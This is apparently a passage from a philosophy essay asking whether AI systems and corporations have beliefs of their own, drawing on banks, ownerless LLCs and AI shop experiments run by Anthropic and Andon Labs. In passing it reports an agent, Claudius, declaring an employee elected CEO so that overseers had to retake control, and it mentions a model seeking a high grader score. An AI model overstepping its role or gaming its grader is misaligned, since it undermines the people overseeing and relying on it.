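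If several banks open in a town and the reckless ones fail, the survivors will tend to be cautious even if nobody planned it. Competition of this kind resembles natural selection, while bonuses and precedents are closer to training because they change a single bank over time. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during a model's reinforcement learning, and we could reasonably ask the same question about a bonus scheme.

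These examples count against Hakli and Mäkelä's view that the core of a group's values is a purpose its members gave it. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that such habits are not part of the core, or that the members could end them by agreeing to stop. But the second answer is about who can change a goal now, not who designed it.

According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, AI developers intend the documents that set out what they want from their models to be provisional. OpenAI's is supposed to apply no more than three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways. Forethought still expects today's choices to have a large influence on later, more powerful models, because current behaviour may carry over into them by default. The officer who forgave one payment influenced her bank in a similar way.

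Both banks and models therefore have some goals that people wrote down and others that developed without a plan, in proportions that vary. A new bank that follows its manual exactly may be more designed than most language models, while a bank with two centuries of habits may be less designed than a model trained on a long constitution. So to tell whose goals a thing acts on, we have to look at the particular goal and what keeps it in place, not just at whether people designed or trained the thing. The bank's practice of forgiving farmers lasts only as long as its officers go along with it, but a goal that a model acquired in training can persist after everyone has stopped wanting the model to have it, until somebody changes the parameters or stops running the model.

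## Does it matter that an AI system can act without people taking part?

Software that is already running doesn't need its programmer to act as a "puppeteer", whereas a corporation needs people whenever it acts. Bhargava and Velasquez rely on this difference when they contrast a reformed racist programmer, whose mortgage software goes on discriminating, with a racist group, which would change along with its members. But a goal that persists after everyone has stopped wanting it still depended on people at the start.

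Both the software and the group need people to begin, but only the group seems to need them to continue. A critic of corporate beliefs could argue that even if the model got its content from people, it did so once, in training, while the bank seems to get its content from them again with every decision.

### When everyone at the bank changes their mind

Suppose over one weekend everyone at the bank comes to think it unfair to hold a southern postcode against an applicant. On Monday, an officer interviews a southern applicant and judges her more favourably than he would have on Friday, without anyone having to rewrite a rule. But the bank also has a program that handles small loans overnight, using a twenty-year-old rule that takes ten points off an applicant's score for a southern postcode. The program will go on rejecting southern applicants until somebody remembers the rule and deletes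 it.

Bhargava and Velasquez partly allow for this, because they say only that the reformed members would begin to remove racist policies. A policy they still have to remove has outlasted their belief in it. The reformed programmer could withdraw his software in the same way. The deciding factor is whether anyone judges a decision when it is made, and corporations make plenty of decisions that nobody judges at the time. For example, nobody at the trading firm B2C2 knew about its 13 sales of ether until they were over.

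An AI system, too, can forget a policy that still exists in writing. Luna is an AI agent that manages a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In August 2026, the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder.

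List states the difference between corporations and AI systems more carefully. He says that AI systems don't need human participation in the way group agents do, and that once running they can potentially work with little or no human input. He sets aside hybrids, such as drones with remote pilots. He also suggests that some AI systems might evolve in an artificial environment and have no human designer or operator. List is answering people who think that humans must always be the ones responsible for what an AI system does. Whether anyone took part clearly matters to that dispute, but it is less clear that it matters for intentionality.

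### Running alone is not enough

Acting without people taking part is not enough to give a system original intentionality. A thermostat can keep the pipes in an empty house from freezing all winter, but few people would conclude that it has its own beliefs about the cold. A shopping list in a drawer also remains about milk without anyone's help, and its intentionality is still derived.

Being able to act without people taking part isn't necessary for underived intentionality either. A patient on a ventilator might not live until morning without her nurses, but her thoughts are still her own, because the nurses don't determine what she thinks. Intentionality is derived only if people supply what the states are about, and people can keep something going without doing that.

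Popa points out in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that engineers use the word "autonomy" for two different things. It can mean functioning without human intervention, or it can mean pursuing goals while adapting to the surroundings. A thermostat needs no intervention but hardly adapts, while a sheepdog adapts constantly even though a shepherd is always whistling commands at it. Someone who infers that a model has goals from the fact that it acts alone has probably confused the two meanings.

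The model's ability to run without people can still be evidence in its favor on the test for interpretation. If it keeps responding to bakeries' finances after everyone has stopped paying attention to it, their attention can't be what connects its states with those finances. But the thermostat's sensor also responds to the temperature when nobody is home, so a defender of the model needs to point to something the thermostat lacks, such as states that training selected for what they indicate.

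### An AI shopkeeper and its helpers

No AI system runs without outside support. The second lender's model needs electricity, cooling and people to replace broken chips, and it computes nothing until a person or another program sends it input. The bank needs electricity and customers too, but it depends on its committee members for more than upkeep, because their votes are part of its judgement about the bakery. An engineer who repairs the model's chips contributes no opinion about the bakery.

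A trial in Anthropic's offices, in which a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop, gives an idea of how much help an AI system needs to run a business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on the trial's second phase. Claudius had lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking costs and customers, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. They also added an agent called Clothius to make merchandise and a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash to set targets.

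The shop opened branches in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic gives Seymour Cash little credit for this, since it approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused. The mandatory checks helped more, and Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory.

The agents still needed a lot of human support. People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Claudius had to check with someone before buying anything. People also stepped in when the agents made bad decisions. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to fix a price for a large delivery of onions in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another time, Claudius announced that an employee had won an election to be CEO, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

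Very little of this help suggests that the agents' states got their content from the helpers. The people who stacked the shelves contributed labour. The employee who knew about the onion law contributed a fact, but a human shopkeeper might learn the same fact from her lawyer, and her belief would still be her own. The overseers could remove a CEO, but so can any board, and that power doesn't make the CEO's beliefs the board's.

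In some of Andon Labs' other businesses, people take part more like contractors. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines where AI agents made all the business decisions. If an agent asked for help with ordering or restocking, the company might provide it for a fee. Luna's shop needed more help at the start. SFist (2026) reports that people signed the lease and that Luna sometimes struggled with permits.

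Andon Labs also put an agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. The company told Mona to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details itself. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in roughly its first month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona got a permit for outdoor seating but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Andon Labs thinks Mona forgot orders it had already placed once they no longer fitted in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Better models have since appeared, so the losses are weak evidence about what AI systems can do now. The forgetting is more relevant here because it means an agent like Mona needs written records to keep a policy going from month to month, as the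 bank does.

### Whose purposes explain what the system does?

Mona worked out many details, but Andon Labs gave it the goal of making a profit. Popa argues that AI systems always depend on human goals in this way. They can be agents in a minimal sense, because they are distinct from their surroundings and act on their own according to a goal or norm. But the goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved the system, and any goals the system sets for itself are only steps towards it. An animal's goals, by contrast, come from survival and reproduction. Popa thinks that even artificial creatures that could reproduce would be serving a research project, since scientists might have given them this ability just to avoid making each generation from scratch.

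Popa's main example is software that monitors a patient's mental health. When the signs are unclear, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the patient accordingly. This behavior makes sense if the overall aim is to get people to seek help, and Popa argues that the workings of the software alone can't explain it.

That depends on what we want to explain. To explain why the software is cautious at all, we have to mention its designers' goals. To explain why it warned this patient tonight, we can say that it detected certain signs and treats a missed crisis as worse than a false alarm. It would have given the same warning even if the designers' company had closed years ago and they had forgotten the project. Their goals were needed to begin with, but it is hard to see how they could be part of what the software is doing tonight.

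Popa could reply that only human goals make the software's behaviour a success or a failure. In one of Popa's cases, a Mars rover learns new ways of exploring and falls into a hole, which is a failure because the rover's purpose was to explore the planet. This seems right for the rover, but a system can also fail by a standard that nobody set for it. For example, a model fails in this way when it tries to get a high score from its grader and misjudges what the grader rewards.

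The argument is much stronger when applied to responsibility, which is mainly what Popa wants to explain. If a robot toy learns to race around a flat and injures a child, its designers may be responsible for the injury even though none of them was there.

In *Extended human agency*, Noller takes the related view that AI extends human agency. This fits a tool in use, such as a walking stick that extends its holder's reach, but it fits the reformed programmer poorly, because his software keeps doing what he now wants it to stop doing.

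### Who reads the states while the system runs?

The bank's staff read its records all day. The finding that the bakery can't repay affects the next application only if the officer who opens the file understands the finding and takes it as the bank's view. The staff's interpretation is therefore part of how the bank works, and without it the finding would no longer affect the bank's decisions.

Whether this makes the finding derived depends on whether the bank's members count as other people. Someone who rereads her own diary isn't depending on anyone else's interpretation. If the members are parts of the bank, their reading of the finding may be like her rereading of the diary. But List insists that a group agent is distinct from each of its members, so it is natural to count them as other people. The more defenders of the bank stress that its readers are parts of it, the harder it is for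 them to rely on its being an agent separate from those readers, and vice versa.

When the model refuses the bakery, its internal states are long lists of numbers that feed into further calculations, and nobody reads them as it works. Researchers can decode some states like these, and Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own into readable text. But the states would have led to the same refusal even if a later translation of them were wrong. Users read only the output, and if the bakery's owner misread the letter as an approval, her mistake would change nothing in the model.

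AI agents also write notes to themselves and read them later. An agent's note about a customer is in English and gets its meaning from English speakers, so its intentionality is derived, just like that of the bank's file. But the model reads the note itself, so the note can guide what the agent does next without any person interpreting it.

One theory of interpretation needs no actual readers. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020), in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, imagine an ideal interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a thing and works out which beliefs and desires make its behaviour most reasonable. The interpreter is only a device for describing how facts about attitudes depend on other facts, so on this theory neither the bank's beliefs nor the model's would disappear just because people stopped reading.

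But the theory needs some content to start from. The interpreter has to know what evidence the thing has taken in and what options it has chosen between, and Brouwer and colleagues grant that these are already about something. The bank can get much of this content from what its members notice and decide, but a model running by itself has no members. For individual people, Brouwer and colleagues refer to theories that explain basic content by its function. A defender of the model would presumably have to say that training gave its states such functions, since the absence of readers doesn't supply them.

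### Companies that nobody runs

A company might also carry on without people. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, explains how to arrange this with an American limited liability company, or LLC, which is a flexible type of company whose owners are called members. It takes four steps:

1. A founder registers the company and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program determines.
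3. The founder transfers the program and its hardware to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The company can then own property and make contracts, although no person governs it from within. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let a company continue after its only member had left. Bayern replies that the founder could set up two companies, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) builds on Bayern's work and finds the prospect of legal entities without human controllers alarming. But such a company could be dangerous whether or not it had any beliefs.

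Bayern points out that the program need not be intelligent. It could be a simple escrow service, which holds a buyer's money and releases it to the seller when a delivery company confirms that the goods have arrived. A company run by such a program would be a legal person and could work for years without anyone taking part. Yet its record that the goods have arrived would have that meaning only because a programmer decided which signal should count as confirmation.

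The "members" of an LLC are its owners, whereas the members of the bank's credit committee judge its loans. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), Bayern notes that employees could keep an LLC going normally while it had no owners. In a later post on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands who are powerless because they can act only unanimously. The employees, unlike the powerless owners, matter to the question of where a company's beliefs get their content.

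### Teams of agents and mixed groups

Brouwer and colleagues imagine a company losing its people more gradually. At first, Starbucks believes that the time is right to expand into Namibia because the head of the relevant division believes it. The company then develops planning software that gives the same verdicts as its staff did, and adopts a policy of following its recommendations. It continues replacing people with machines until no people are left. Since the company behaves exactly as before, Brouwer and colleagues see no reason to stop attributing the same attitudes to it.

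This is a good argument that a corporation's attitudes don't have to belong to an organisation of people, but it doesn't show that the content of those attitudes has the same source throughout. At the start, the corporation's belief is about Namibia because an executive's belief is. At the end, what the belief is about depends on the software, and software that follows hand-written rules may get its content from programmers in a way that a trained system doesn't.

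Most real cases are in between. A 2025 workshop in Oxford, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, addressed whether AI systems could be members of group agents. Suppose the bank gives Brandt's seat on the committee to the second lender's model. Ames and Costa disagree about whether a café's security covers its debt, so the model has the deciding vote. The bank can reach a judgement about the security even if nothing inside the model is about the security, because the bank's rules count a certain output as a "yes". Brouwer and colleagues make a similar point about a taxi company's rain sensor, whose signal can be part of the company's evidence although the sensor believes nothing. So giving a machine a place in a group doesn't settle whether the machine has beliefs.

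A group can also consist entirely of AI agents. Brouwer and colleagues suggest that an agent is collective if its agency comes from interacting parts, some of which contribute through their own agency. Claudius and Seymour Cash might qualify, since one asked for discounts and the other approved or refused them, although both ran on the same underlying model. But if the two agents had beliefs, a critic could say that the shop's beliefs were derived from theirs, just as the bank's are said to be derived from its members'. A team of AI agents can therefore run without people and still be open to the objection that it is made of other minds. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" without any person taking part, but those messages had little to do with the shop's goals.

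The table compares these cases on the four differences. It adds one case, in which a clerk at the second lender has to press a key before each of the model's letters goes out, and always does so without reading the letter.

| Case | Do people's judgements help make up its decisions? | Did a legal act create it? | Did training shape how it decides? | Can it decide and act without a person taking part? |
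|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank, deciding by committee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The shopkeepers' unregistered lending club | Yes | No | No | No |
| An LLC with employees but no owners | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The thermostat in an empty house | No | No | No | Yes |
| The second lender's model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same model, with the clerk | No | No | Yes | No |
| An LLC run by a simple escrow program | No | Yes | No | Yes |
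| An LLC run by a trained model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The team of agents in Anthropic's shop | Rarely, though the AI agents' might | No | Yes | Partly |
| A committee of two people and the model | Yes, in part | Yes | In part | No |

The LLC with the escrow program and the LLC with the trained model are both legal persons that run without people. They differ only in the model's training, so if the second LLC has a better claim to beliefs of its own, that training must be the reason.

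Once the lender has the clerk sign off each refusal, the model can't refuse anyone without a person taking part, but its states are about whatever they were about before. If she instead read each file and overruled the model when she disagreed, the lender's refusals would depend partly on her judgement of the applicants. The dismissal at Luna's shop may have been more like this. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna recommended the dismissal and that people reviewed it before carrying it out. If they weighed the evidence themselves, the decision was partly theirs, but if they only signed it off, they added no more to its content than the clerk does.
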